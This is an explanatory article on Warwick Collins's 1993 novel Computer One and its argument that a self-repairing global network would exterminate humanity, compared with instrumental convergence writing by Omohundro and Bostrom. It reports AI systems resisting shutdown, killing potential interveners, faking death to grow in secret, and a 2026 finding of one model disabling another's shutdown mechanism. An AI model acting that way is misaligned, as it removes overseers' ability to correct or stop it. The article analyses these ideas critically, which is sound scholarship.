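# Computer One, Warwick Collins's 1993 novel about a global computer that sets out to destroy humanity

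## What is Computer One, and how was it received?

*Computer One* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Warwick Collins. No Exit Press published it in Britain in 1993. It is set early in the twenty-first century, when a single international computer network, also called Computer One, runs production, transport and energy for the whole world and maintains itself. A biology professor named Enzo Yakuda correctly concludes that the network will come to treat human beings as a threat and try to wipe them out.

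Murderous computers were common in science fiction long before 1993, and the basic plot of Computer One is familiar, but Collins gave more thought than most authors to the computer's motive. The network has a seemingly harmless built-in command to find and repair faults, and Yakuda argues that this command is enough to cause a war with humanity. Collins meant the argument seriously and repeated it in a 1997 non-fiction essay.

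### Warwick Collins

Collins was born in Johannesburg in December 1948 and came to Britain in 1959, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Collins, Warwick*. His father wrote novels under the name Robin Cranford, and the South African government banned one of them. Collins attended the King's School in Canterbury from 1962 to 1966 and then took a degree in biology at the University of Sussex (Sawbridge, 2025, *OKS Book of the Month*).

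Collins's tutor at Sussex was John Maynard Smith, a leading theoretical biologist, and by the usual account of Collins's life the two fell out in 1975 over natural selection. Collins held that selection can only choose among variants that already exist, and that it narrows a population towards the one type best suited to its surroundings. He thought that evolution had on the whole moved towards more variety and complexity, so something else must drive it, and he wanted to look for a theory of variation. Maynard Smith warned him that he could not support work on a rival to natural selection, and Collins gave up science. This is Collins's side of the quarrel, and his obituaries leave it out. His later dissent is better documented. The SF Encyclopedia entry mentions his public statements against the standard theory, and in 2009 he published *A Silent Gene Theory of Evolution*.

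After university he designed yachts. He invented the tandem keel, intended to give a boat high performance without making it sit deep in the water, and started the British challenge for the 1987 America's Cup. In his obituary of Collins, *Eight Bells*, Hollom (2013), a fellow designer on that project, credited him with saving the challenge at the last moment by persuading Admiral Sir Ian Easton to raise the deposit through his contacts at British Aerospace. Hollom liked Collins and owed him a career, but remembered him as easy to fall out with, and the two had gone many years without speaking. Collins died on 10 February 2013, aged 64.

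Collins's first novel was *Challenge* (1990), which began a trilogy of near-future thrillers set mostly at sea. *Computer One*, his only novel about computers, came out in the same year as the last of the three. Reviewers paid more attention to the novels he wrote next: *The Rationalist*, a historical novel about eighteenth-century Lymington, the Hampshire town where he lived, and *Gents*, about three West Indian immigrants who run a public lavatory in London.

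### The story

Yakuda, a Zen Buddhist close to retirement, teaches on a Californian campus. A lifetime of study has given him an obsession instead of inner calm. Computer One handles manufacturing, commerce and even the climate, so people have very little to do, and society's main remaining problem is how to fill the spare time. The computer is also the only authoritative source of information, unlike the World Wide Web, whose millions of authors contradict each other.

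Kirkus Reviews' *Computer One*, a notice of the American edition, gives the fullest summary of what follows. In a speech at a symposium on leisure, Yakuda warns his audience about the network. He draws on Darwin, Konrad Lorenz (the Austrian zoologist who wrote about aggression in animals) and a sudden rise in atmospheric radioactivity. He argues that the network is now a species in its own right and has begun to eliminate its chief rival, humanity.

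Yakuda has dreaded making this speech. According to the American publisher's blurb, reproduced in Goodreads' *Computer One*, his nightmare is that by raising the alarm he may bring on the annihilation he wants to prevent. Soon after the lecture, he is walking with a colleague when the mirrors of a solar power station turn and focus sunlight on them. The colleague burns to death. Yakuda is burned but survives because a group of "externals" finds him. Externals live outside normal society because they fear the network. The group lives underground, keeps away from surface dwellers, and belongs to a wider web of similar groups.

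The externals are slow to believe Yakuda, even though distrust of the network is why they went underground. They accept his warning only when a virus, evidently a biological one, kills a neighbouring group despite all its precautions. Yakuda then joins a team of specialists trying to build a weapon against the network. While they work, Computer One exterminates the society he came from, along with animal and plant life. The team finishes its weapon, a computer virus, and uses it to disable the network. They then return to base and find what the Kirkus reviewer called an "all-too-human tragedy".

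According to the reviewer, the network destroys human society on the surface and all animals and plants. Yakuda and his team are still alive when the network stops working, so the extermination is incomplete. No reviewer revealed what the tragedy at the base is, or how many externals elsewhere survive the war. The tragedy is called "human", which may mean that people caused it rather than the machine, but that is a guess from one phrase. It is also hard to see what any survivors would eat. The blurb mentions the annihilation of the entire human race, but this describes Yakuda's fear and not necessarily the ending.

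The radioactivity and the dead plants suggest what kind of threat Collins had in mind. Computer One kills everything alive on the planet, though it could have killed only people if it just wanted them out of the way. This fits the idea of a new species with no use for the old biosphere better than it fits a quarrel between masters and servants.

### Editions

No Exit Press first published the novel as a 272-page trade paperback. An online catalogue entry, *Computer One*, dates this edition to 27 May 1993. No Exit released a cheaper paperback in 1994, priced at £5.99 according to Author Wars' *Computer One*, a record in a bibliographic database.

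Sources disagree about when the next publisher, Marion Boyars, brought out its hardcover. The SF Encyclopedia gives 1998, but the American book trade reviewed it in November 1997, and Kirkus Reviews gave the publication date as 1 November. The hardcover probably came out in autumn 1997 with the next year's date in its imprint, as sometimes happens with autumn books. Another catalogue entry gives 1998 as the imprint year and September 1997 as the publication date. Collins wrote a new introduction for this edition about the novel's origins. Author Wars lists it as *Introduction to 1997 Edition of Computer One*, which shows that he meant it to appear in 1997, the same year as his essay making the same argument.

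Sodalite, a small audio and ebook imprint, revived the novel in 2019. The actor Todd Boyce reads the audiobook, and its Audible description calls the novel "a cult classic written in 1991". That would mean Collins wrote it two years before it was published, during the period when he was writing his sailing thrillers. This may well be true, since novels often wait that long, but the claim comes from sales copy written almost three decades later, so 1993 is the date to use when deciding who thought of an idea first.

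### Reviews and readers

The book seems to have attracted very little attention in Britain when it came out. No British review from 1993 has surfaced. The contents list of *Vector* (October/November 1993), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association, shows reviews of nearly sixty books, including Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and new fiction by David Brin, but not Collins's novel. An earlier or later issue could have reviewed it. Collins did get attention in the general press that winter for a different book, *The Rationalist*, which The Spectator (1994) reviewed warmly in January, with comparisons to John Fowles and to the landscape painters Cotman and Crome.

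Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is supposed to have said of the novel, "It really scared me...move over Hal!" Hal is the ship's computer that kills its crew in the film. Sarah Bronte Connor, a reader who had bought a copy, reported on Goodreads in 2014 that the quote appears on the cover. She had no obvious reason to make it up, and such quotes are common on covers. But neither the blurb of the American edition nor the audiobook description mentions Clarke, and it would be strange for two publishers to leave out their best selling point. The endorsement remains unconfirmed until someone produces a jacket that carries it.

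American critics reviewed the book in 1997, after Collins had won praise for *The Rationalist* and *Gents*. The Kirkus Reviews critic thought this earlier novel less subtle than those two. The reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *Computer One* (1997) complained first that the premise was old, citing "Answer", a very short 1954 story by the American writer Fredric Brown. In it, engineers connect all the computers on all the inhabited planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and kills the man who jumps for the switch.

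The comparison is fair to the premise. In both works, a linked network escapes human control and a man who sees the danger becomes a target. But Brown's story is about a page long and doesn't explain why a machine would turn on its makers, because the joke works without an explanation. That motive takes up a large part of *Computer One*, and the reviewer's judgment that Collins "doesn't add much spin" to the premise overlooks it.

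The second complaint in Publishers Weekly, that Collins substitutes exposition for setting and character, is harder to answer. The reviewer thought the plot moved quickly mainly because of this substitution. The reviewer also found the novel's treatment of its themes superficial, despite all the philosophical talk, and said it read like "little more than an outline" for a better book yet to be written. The Kirkus Reviews critic found the story "chilling" but was just as critical of how it was told, calling it "talky", with talking heads and pontificating that recalled Ayn Rand, the novelist whose heroes explain her philosophy for pages.

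Both reviews are a paragraph long and were written for booksellers and librarians deciding what to order. They are good evidence of how the book reads, but neither reviewer tried to test Yakuda's reasoning, so the reviews are no evidence of whether it is sound.

The novel looks somewhat better in hindsight. The SF Encyclopedia entry treats its picture of a computer-run world whose inhabitants have too much leisure as an early hint of themes that later became common in fiction about the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence outruns human control and understanding. The entry is less favorable about the rest of the novel, which it describes as a move into conspiracy plotting. It also links Yakuda's controversial speech to Collins's own public quarrel with evolutionary theory. That link seems right, because Yakuda is a biologist presenting colleagues with a theory they do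 not want to hear, and Collins had been in a similar position, or believed he had.

Readers have been divided over the book, though more of them like it than not. Ninety people rated it on Goodreads, giving it an average of about 3.8 out of 5, and only eight gave it fewer than three stars. Those who wrote at length tended to either love it or strongly dislike it. An IT engineer with fifteen years' experience called it one of the scariest books he had read and saw parallels with how technology had developed. Another reader found the computing "painfully poor" and the dialogue a string of lectures, and also compared the book to Ayn Rand's work. A listener on Audible praised the sentence-level writing, which hardly anyone else has done. People who rate an obscure novel have usually sought it out, so the average rating is somewhat inflated.

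The most useful of these responses is *'Computer One' by Warwick Collins* (Brikman, 2024), in which the programmer Yevgeniy Brikman gave the novel three out of five. He criticised its flat characters, its odd descriptions of how the computer and the viruses work, and its inclusion of only one woman, who has no lines and whose only role is to sleep with two of the men. Much of the interesting material comes in an academic talk, which he found dry. He liked the talk's reasoning, especially the idea that an outside observer can't easily tell aggression from an intelligent being's defence against a danger it expects. This reminded him of the "dark forest" of later science fiction, in which civilisations in space destroy each other on discovery because none can be sure that the others will stay peaceful. Ten years earlier, Connor had made a similar connection to *The Killing Star*, a novel by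 Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski in which aliens attack humanity before it can become dangerous to them.

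## How does the novel get from self-repair to extermination?

The reasoning that Brikman liked and the American reviewers passed over begins with an instruction any engineer might give. No extract from the novel seems to be freely available, so this account relies on reviewers' and publishers' reports of Yakuda's lecture, and on a short essay in which Collins made the same argument in his own name. The essay, "Lock up your laptops", appeared in Prospect, a British monthly magazine of politics and ideas, in December 1997.

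### From repair to self-defence

The argument has five steps:

1. The network has a built-in instruction to repair itself.
2. A system that repairs itself well doesn't wait for breakdowns. It also scans for malfunctions that might happen later.
3. The scan takes in the network's surroundings as well as its own parts, because a fault can start outside the machine.
4. Human beings live at the edge of the network's operations and can still intervene in them, so they count as a possible source of malfunction.
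5. Removing a possible source of malfunction is maintenance, so the network removes human beings.

In the essay, Collins reaches only the fourth step. He concludes that a simple self-repair instruction would work like a drive for self-defence and create "behaviour similar to paranoia". That is far short of extermination, since a paranoid system might just lock its doors or keep spare copies of itself. The fifth step comes from the novel. As Brikman summarised it in *'Computer One' by Warwick Collins*, the computer believes that people will eventually threaten it, so it acts first.

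"Intervene" covers a technician changing a part or a programmer rewriting an instruction, as well as a saboteur pulling out a cable. Good intentions would be little protection, because the fourth step depends on what people can do to the network rather than what they want, and a loyal engineer with full access could do more damage than an outside vandal.

Collins himself raised the objection that it is anthropomorphic to assume a computer would want to take over. He answered that the argument doesn't depend on the computer wanting to. The designers put in a repair instruction, and the hostile behaviour follows from carrying it out thoroughly. He wrote that the effect would be "analogous to" a motive of self-defence, which describes what the network would do and leaves open whether it would feel anything.

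Collins had already made this argument in The Spectator in October 1994, in an article called "Not with a bang but a bleep", and the magazine printed two hostile letters a week later. In *Switching off*, Partridge (1994), a professor of computer science with 25 years in AI research, sarcastically argued that the real menace was vacuum cleaners, since they are single-mindedly motivated to clean and are all connected through the National Grid. Collins's reply, *Digit dig* (Collins, 1994), only called this a typical response from a computer scientist. He could have answered that vacuum cleaners share electricity but no information, and that they don't look for threats to their own working. Partridge's more serious point was that the history of AI was one of failed predictions and scaled-down goals, which was fair in 1994 but is no longer true.

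Collins dealt with consciousness separately. He thought people took comfort from the idea that computers can't be conscious and therefore can't replace us, and he called this a non sequitur. Mammals, he wrote, did not have to reproduce all the attributes of dinosaurs before they replaced them. An asteroid was the main cause of that replacement, but he was right that a successor needn't resemble what came before. He then argued that a lack of consciousness might even be an advantage to the machine, because it could reach a "decision" to eliminate humans without being hindered by a conscience. He admitted that this was the "most stark and melodramatic" way of putting it. The lack of a conscience would remove one possible restraint on the network, but it wouldn't give the network a reason to kill anyone.

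The five steps also assume that the network can survive without people. If it relied on them to make its chips and run its power stations, killing them would damage the network, and a competent repair system would avoid that. Collins therefore began the essay by arguing that computers would become self-sufficient. He predicted that within forty years they would control the factories that make computers, in a "closed loop" of manufacture, and that their connection to the energy supply would eventually let them power themselves. He thought this required no special technical breakthrough.

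Cahn (1994), the other Spectator correspondent, had denied that computers could do this, pointing out that a computer may design a microcircuit but cannot copy a circuit mask, cut metal or mould plastics, and that "Man does all that." He was describing the factories of 1994, while Collins's forecast runs to 2037, so they were partly discussing different periods. In the novel, Collins assumes that computers can do this work, since Computer One already runs production, energy and its own upkeep.

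### Yakuda's lecture

Yakuda starts from the same self-repair instruction and, according to the description that Sawbridge reproduced, believes he can prove where it leads. He is a biologist, and his lecture adds a second argument, about species.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Yakuda reasons that the network replicates itself and is therefore a species by definition. Publishers Weekly described his theory that Computer One might evolve far enough to compete with humanity for its ecological niche. A niche is roughly how a species lives, including the food, space and conditions it depends on. Ecologists have long held that two species living on the same limited resources in the same place can't coexist indefinitely, because the better competitor crowds out the other.

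Collins used a slightly milder form of the same rule in the essay. He wrote that species in different niches may live side by side, but when they share one, "one species usually ousts the other." He argued that artificial intelligence shares our niche because it is increasingly present wherever people are, though being in the same places is a weaker condition than living on the same resources. He also thought it was evolving phenomenally faster than we are, and he saw a trend behind its evolution. More advanced animals have a higher proportion of nervous tissue, which works partly by electricity, so he speculated that some future species would be entirely electrical, like a computer. This is the weakest part of the essay, since a trend among animals is no evidence that machines will continue it.

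Collins relies on competition between species, although he disputed natural selection. His objection was about where new kinds of creature come from, and in this case he had an explanation, because human minds had made the new species.

If people are in danger because they can interfere with the network, as the self-repair argument holds, they might save themselves by giving up the power to interfere. That wouldn't help if the niche argument is right and they are competitors, because even a harmless competitor takes up room. The niche argument also doesn't depend on any instruction from the designers, so it would apply to any machine that replicated itself and needed what humans need.

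Yakuda's other authority is Konrad Lorenz. In *On Aggression* (1963), Lorenz argued that fighting is a useful instinct that spaces out the members of a species so that they don't exhaust the resources around them. He didn't regard it as wicked, and he described how some aggressive behaviour had evolved into harmless ritual.

How Yakuda uses Lorenz's work is uncertain, because the reviewers mention little more than his name. The work also fits Yakuda's argument awkwardly, since Lorenz was writing about fights within a single species and Yakuda's main claim is that the network is a separate one. Yakuda most likely uses it to argue that aggression doesn't require malice. If aggression is a working part of an animal, like its teeth, then a biologist can call a machine aggressive without claiming that it hates anybody.

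That would lead naturally to the idea Brikman picked out, the difficulty of telling aggression from defence against an expected threat. A bystander who sees someone turn a mirror on a man and burn him to death can't see which motive was behind it. Similarly, if engineers build a device to shut the network down, purely as a precaution, their work looks to the network much like preparation for an attack.

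### What the network does

The only physical evidence in Yakuda's lecture is the rise in radioactivity, and he infers that the network is causing it. The Publishers Weekly reviewer treated this as a fact that Yakuda learns, so Yakuda seems to be right. The mirrors, the virus and the destruction on the surface then confirm his prediction.

The two trade reviews don't establish the network's motive. Neither reviewer mentions a scene in which the network explains itself, and all its actions would fit a machine defending itself, a species eliminating competitors from its niche, or a machine with some quite different purpose. Plants can't interfere with a computer, so their deaths fit the self-repair argument only if the network killed them to starve people, or if radiation meant for people also killed the plants.

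### The danger of giving a warning

The American publisher's blurb doesn't explain why raising the alarm should bring on the disaster, but the reason follows fairly easily from the fourth step. People count as a possible fault because they can intervene. As long as nobody thinks the network is dangerous, nobody has a reason to intervene, and the threat to it stays remote. After a convincing public warning, people begin to discuss shutting the network down, and some start working on how to do it. The network runs nearly everything, so it is well placed to find out. Yakuda would then have made a theoretical threat real and given the network a good reason to strike early.

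Staying silent is no better. If he is right, the network's scan will eventually reach humanity, and people will be unprepared. Speaking out would bring the danger sooner and leave them only slightly less helpless. Quietly warning a few specialists seems the obvious alternative, and he ends up doing something close to that underground with the externals, but only after he has given the speech.

The novel doesn't settle whether Yakuda's speech provoked the extermination. The attack with the mirrors comes soon afterwards, which suggests that the network knew of the speech. But the radioactivity had risen before he spoke, since he cited it as evidence. If the network caused that rise, the extermination was already under way, and Yakuda can at most have sped it up and made himself its top target.

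Collins showed a trace of the same worry in his journalism. In a passage of the Spectator article that Partridge quoted mockingly, he urged people who shared his concern to proceed with "proper caution" and to aim to start a responsible discussion, not to generate alarm. He may have had Yakuda's problem in mind, but it is at least as likely that he wanted to avoid looking like a crank. An article in a national weekly would also be hard to hide from a computer network. By 1997 he had dropped most of the caution, and he told Prospect's readers that they could consider their future reasonably safe for two or three decades at most.

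### Rules and switches

Most people would first suggest that the designers forbid the network to hurt anyone, or turn it off when it misbehaves. The essay from the same year as the American edition covers both proposals. Collins's introduction to that edition may also discuss safeguards, but the reviewers didn't describe its contents. The publisher advertised it as a long account of the novel's "controversial origins" and "startling nature".

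The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders, and the third requires it to protect itself, so long as this doesn't conflict with the other two. Computer One has something like the third law but not the first two.

Collins gave three reasons why nobody could simply add the first law. One was the arrival of neural networks, computer systems that weigh many uncertain considerations and learn from experience. He argued that because such a system keeps revising what it knows, no instruction given to it can be absolute. He didn't ask why the instruction to self-repair should be any more durable. He also called these systems "parallel inference" computers, which was the name of a different technology, but the mislabeling doesn't affect his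 point about learning.

Collins thought his next reason mattered more. Asimov imagined separate robots, each with the laws inside it. Collins argued that when one computer can read everything in another in real time, the two become a single organism, even if they are miles apart. The internet was joining computers in this way. People had designed the individual machines, but no one had designed the whole, so no single designer could put the laws into it.

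His last reason was that future computer systems would behave more like living things than like the physical machines Asimov had in mind, and the behaviour of a living thing is hard to predict from its parts. His example was the Wall Street crash of 1987. Each trading computer was supposed to buy and sell sensibly, but once selling sped up, the connected computers sold still more and drove prices down further. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the computers caused. Collins also said that only a human decision to shut the markets prevented a bigger fall, but the New York Stock Exchange stayed open. If he had been right, the crash would be an example of people successfully switching a system off.

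Cahn had recommended switching off in 1994. He wrote that human operators can use their fingers to turn computers off or break the connections between them, so man is quite safe "as long as man retains use of his prehensile finger". He compared the switch to an instant anaesthetic, or a reversible murder. Collins replied that no single finger could turn off a huge network that controlled power stations and hospitals. His objection is partly about the network's size and partly about the harm of shutting it down, since the hospitals would shut down too.

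Collins gave a better answer three years later in Prospect, where he invited readers to switch off the internet there and then. They couldn't, because nobody had designed, built and installed a switch. People who weren't worried about computers because they could always turn them off were therefore mistaken, since a switch would exist only if enough people worried first. Even then, they would have to agree on whether a national government or an international body should control it, and persuade the public to accept an authority that could cut off everyone's communications. Collins saw no sign of the political will for this.

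Collins thought that people could build switches and "fire-breaks" into the network, but that they wouldn't do it in time. The characters in the novel don't, so they have to invent an off switch, the virus that finally stops Computer One, in the middle of a war. Building a switch earlier would have had a risk that Collins doesn't discuss in the essay. A switch would let people intervene, so by the fourth step of the argument, installing one would make them more of a threat to the network. They would have to do it while the network was still too limited to notice or object.

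## Did the novel anticipate instrumental convergence?

The novel anticipated instrumental convergence only in part. Collins described one machine whose harmless-looking instruction gives it a reason to kill people. He does not seem to have made the broader claim of instrumental convergence, that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, including their own survival. Other writers had come closer to that claim before 1993, and no later work on AI risk seems to cite the novel as a forerunner.

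### The thesis

The modern form of the idea comes from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008.

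Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a robot whose only goal is to play chess, to show that even a harmless goal can cause trouble. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because playing no more games is a terrible outcome by its own standards. It will do this although nobody gave it a fear of death or an instruction to survive. He also expected it to break into other machines and copy itself, and to take resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

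Suppose the robot expects to win V more games if it keeps running, and there is a probability p that someone will unplug it unless it resists. If resisting would use time and energy that could have won it c games, it gains by resisting whenever pV is greater than c. The same reasoning applies if V and c count paperclips or digits of pi, which is why Omohundro could tell his audience that he didn't care what the goal was.

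Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called Omohundro's work pioneering and gave the claim its present name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file because not doing so would interfere with their other goals.

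Bostrom argued that an agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only if its final goal concerns the future and it can do more for that goal by continuing to exist. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, so he thought preserving its goals could be more important than preserving itself.

### Where self-preservation comes from

In Collins's novel, the network preserves itself because its engineers told it to keep itself in repair. The danger therefore seems avoidable, since they could have left that instruction out or limited it to the network's own parts. Yakuda would then have had to rely on his argument about competing species. Omohundro's chess robot is given no such instruction, so the same fix would not work on it.

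Computer One treats staying in working order as close to a final goal, and killing people as a means to it. The final goal of Omohundro's chess robot is chess. It needs to stay switched on to play, so it stops anyone who tries to unplug it. Collins therefore shows how self-preservation can lead to attack, but not how an unrelated goal can lead to self-preservation, which is the main point of Omohundro's example.

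Collins and Omohundro give very similar accounts of why a machine would act against people who could shut it down. In a later article, quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), Omohundro returned to the chess robot and supposed that it expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. It would then have a reason to adopt "the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist". Collins had published the equivalent step 21 years earlier. Omohundro's robot has this reason if the roboticist is likely to try again, whereas Computer One acts against people who merely could intervene.

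Bostrom's nearest equivalent to the self-repair instruction is in a footnote about a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. The machine can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps checking, and it may go on gathering resources for more checks as long as it has nothing better to do. Self-repair is open-ended in the same way, since no inspection can prove that nothing will ever go wrong. Collins saw this when he compared the network's behaviour to paranoia, but he applied the point only to repair. Bostrom's footnote suggests that almost any finished job could lead to endless checking.

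Collins and Omohundro disagree about whether a machine keeps the goals it starts with. Collins argued against Asimov's first law on the assumption that a learning system can drift away from any instruction. Omohundro expected a capable system to protect its goals. His example was a book-loving machine that an arsonist persuades to burn books. By the machine's present standards this change would be a disaster, so it has good reason to protect itself from such changes.

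If Omohundro is right, Collins's objection to Asimov is much weaker, because a machine with the law as a final goal would defend it. The designers would have to state the law correctly at the start, though, since the machine would defend a badly worded version just as firmly. Omohundro's view also supports Collins in one respect, because it gives a reason why the self-repair instruction would last.

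### Why people are in danger

Computer One has a reason to kill people because they can interfere with it. Bostrom also noted that human beings might be threats, but added that they "certainly constitute physical resources". An agent that wanted as much matter and energy as possible could have a use for the atoms in people's bodies, and for the land and sunlight they depend on, even if people were powerless to stop it.

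Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the resource argument into mathematics. They divided the world into n regions, gave each region i a state sᵢ, and had the machine score the world by adding up its scores for the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The machine is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. It may still have reason to interfere with people who live in such a region, because it could use their resources elsewhere. If it can extract those resources without permanently using up anything it needs in other regions, taking them never lowers its total score, and raises it whenever the extra resources allow an improvement in another region. Leaving the people alone is then at best equally good. The machine would trade with them only as long as trade gained it more than force would.

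This result depends on the machine always choosing the best plan open to it, and the mathematics is simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares said. But it clearly shows how a machine could endanger people without being hostile to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also mentioned a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build more computers.

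Collins came closest to this idea with his niche argument, since competition for a niche is largely competition for resources. But in the Prospect essay he didn't say which resources machines and people would compete for, or that having more of them would help the machines achieve some other goal.

The extermination of plants in the novel fits a search for resources better than it fits self-repair, since forests take up land and sunlight that a machine could use for solar power. But none of the reviewers mentioned the network using the cleared land, so this is only a possible reading.

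### One goal or many

On this evidence, Collins found one case of instrumental reasoning but didn't claim that different goals lead to the same behaviour. To make that claim, he would have had to show that the behaviour stayed the same when the goal changed, and in his essay he considered only the self-repair instruction. Omohundro did change the goal, choosing chess, which has no connection to survival.

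He could have drawn a fairly general conclusion from it. Every large network needs maintenance whatever its job is, so engineers would probably give nearly all of them an instruction to repair themselves. Networks that ran banks, hospitals and railways would then all treat people as possible faults. But they would behave alike because engineers had given them the same instruction, and a network without it would be safe. Omohundro claims that leaving the instruction out would make little difference.

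The niche argument is general too, but it relies on competition between species. It doesn't require the machine to reason from a goal to a means, just as one species of weed can crowd out another without planning anything.

Yakuda's lecture in the novel is much longer than the essay and may go further, but nothing readers reported suggests that it does. Brikman thought of the dark forest rather than instrumental convergence, though that term was well established by 2024, when he was writing.

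### Earlier statements

Several people had published parts of the argument long before Collins. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects many of them in a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from 1863 to 1993. Luke Muehlhauser, who posted it online as lukeprog, ran the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, at the time.

In "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors and called for war to the death against every machine. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, drew attention to a gentler part of the letter. Butler expected machines to treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would still need someone to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. Computer One does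 all this for itself, so the people in the novel have lost the protection Butler expected. Butler also saw that machines might one day reproduce without help.

The world of Collins's novel closely resembles that of E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a global Machine with a "mending apparatus" looks after people who have little to do except exchange ideas. But Computer One is dangerous because its repair system works too well, whereas Forster's Machine fails because its mending apparatus falls into disrepair.

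Stories about harmless instructions with dreadful results were not new either. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The danger in Collins's version is harder to spot because the self-repair instruction, unlike the robots' orders, doesn't mention people at all.

Two famous films had already shown computers killing people who might shut them down. The defence computer in *The Terminator* (1984) attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to its existence, which is Collins's plot without his explanation. Hal, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is arguably closer to instrumental convergence than Computer One, because by his account he stays switched on for the sake of the mission. He kills most of the crew after learning they may disconnect him, which he says would put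 the mission at risk.

In 1970 the British mathematician I. J. Good explained why cutting the power might not stop an "ultraintelligent" machine. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should monitor the machine's motives, as they should those of politicians. Collins doubted the off switch because nobody had built one for the internet. Good's reason is more worrying, because his machine could defeat a switch that people had installed, but he didn't explain why it would try to stay on.

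Muehlhauser gave the credit for convergent instrumental goals in fiction to *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan about a program that spreads by breaking into computers. The program makes itself more intelligent, comes to seek self-preservation and resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The novel covers more of Bostrom's list than *Computer One* does and was published 16 years earlier. But Ryan, like Collins, showed only one case, which can't establish that programs with other goals would behave the same way. Muehlhauser was reading Bostrom's idea back into the novel.

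The AI researcher Hugo de Garis anticipated other parts of Collins's case in 1989. He expected the great political question of the next century to be whether people or machines would be the dominant species. He thought Asimov's laws unsuitable for machines that experiment on their own structure, and Collins later made a similar point about neural networks. De Garis also gave a clearer resource motive than Collins did, suggesting that if materials ran short, machines might decide to remove humans as the "hungriest" of the inferior species.

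Collins's own contribution was probably the reasoning that leads from maintenance to pre-emption. None of these earlier writers started with an ordinary engineering instruction, extended it to faults that hadn't happened yet, and then counted people among the possible faults. Some forgotten story may well have done so first, since Muehlhauser called his timeline incomplete, and Taylor and Dorin ended their survey in the 1950s and searched mainly in English.

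### Who has cited the novel

No work on AI risk has been found that cites *Computer One* as a forerunner. Muehlhauser left it out of his timeline and references, although the timeline covers fiction and continues to 1993, the year the novel was published. He may not have known of it, or he may have thought it added nothing new. Bostrom didn't mention Collins when he credited Omohundro. The closest thing to recognition is the SF Encyclopedia's remark about early hints of Singularity fiction, which concerns the novel's setting and not its argument.

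Anthony Berglas, an Australian software engineer, would have been a likely person to cite the novel. His 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, argues from evolution, as Collins did. Berglas wrote that the only intelligences left over time will be those that survived, and that an AI would see little reason to keep people who use up resources and might endanger it. Unlike Collins, he also stated the general claim that controlling one's environment is a subgoal of almost any other goal. Even an AI that wanted to prolong human life, he argued, would first have to go on existing. The essay lists Omohundro, Good and the television serial *A for Andromeda* in its bibliography but never mentions Collins. Whether Berglas cited him in a later book is unconfirmed.

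The resemblance between Collins and these later authors is therefore no evidence that any of them read him. Omohundro drew on the economics of rational choice, which Collins didn't use, and Berglas reached similar conclusions from Darwin's ideas alone. Muehlhauser compiled the timeline partly to help people judge how often others arrive at such ideas independently. Collins may be another example, but it is unclear how independent he was. Asimov is the only earlier writer on intelligent machines he named in the essay.

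## Does the argument hold?

Yakuda turns out to be right in the novel, but Collins chose that outcome, so it isn't evidence that the argument holds in the real world. There, the argument from self-repair to extermination depends on four assumptions, which Collins either argued for briefly or took for granted. The network has to act as one agent. Its repair goal has to be open-ended and outweigh its other goals. It has to be able to survive without people, and attacking them has to serve it better than deterrence, bargaining or making itself hard to switch off.

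### One network or many

Collins thought computers with full access to each other's information become a single organism. But sharing information doesn't give computers a shared goal. Rival banks' computers exchange data while working for different owners. Collins's example of the 1987 crash counts against him, because a single agent managing everyone's shares would have tried not to drive down their value. The crash shows that a network can do harm nobody intended, but not that it can pick out enemies and plan a campaign against them.

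A network might not have goals at all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the case for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) cite the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. The usual reply is that systems with goals are better at long, complicated jobs, so engineers will build them on purpose or training will produce them by accident. Running the world's production and energy is an extremely long and complicated job.

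Collins's argument may not depend on a single organism anyway. Bales and his colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a large population of separate systems could seize power if they cooperated. Some evidence suggests that language models, the systems behind chatbots, will protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with in the past.

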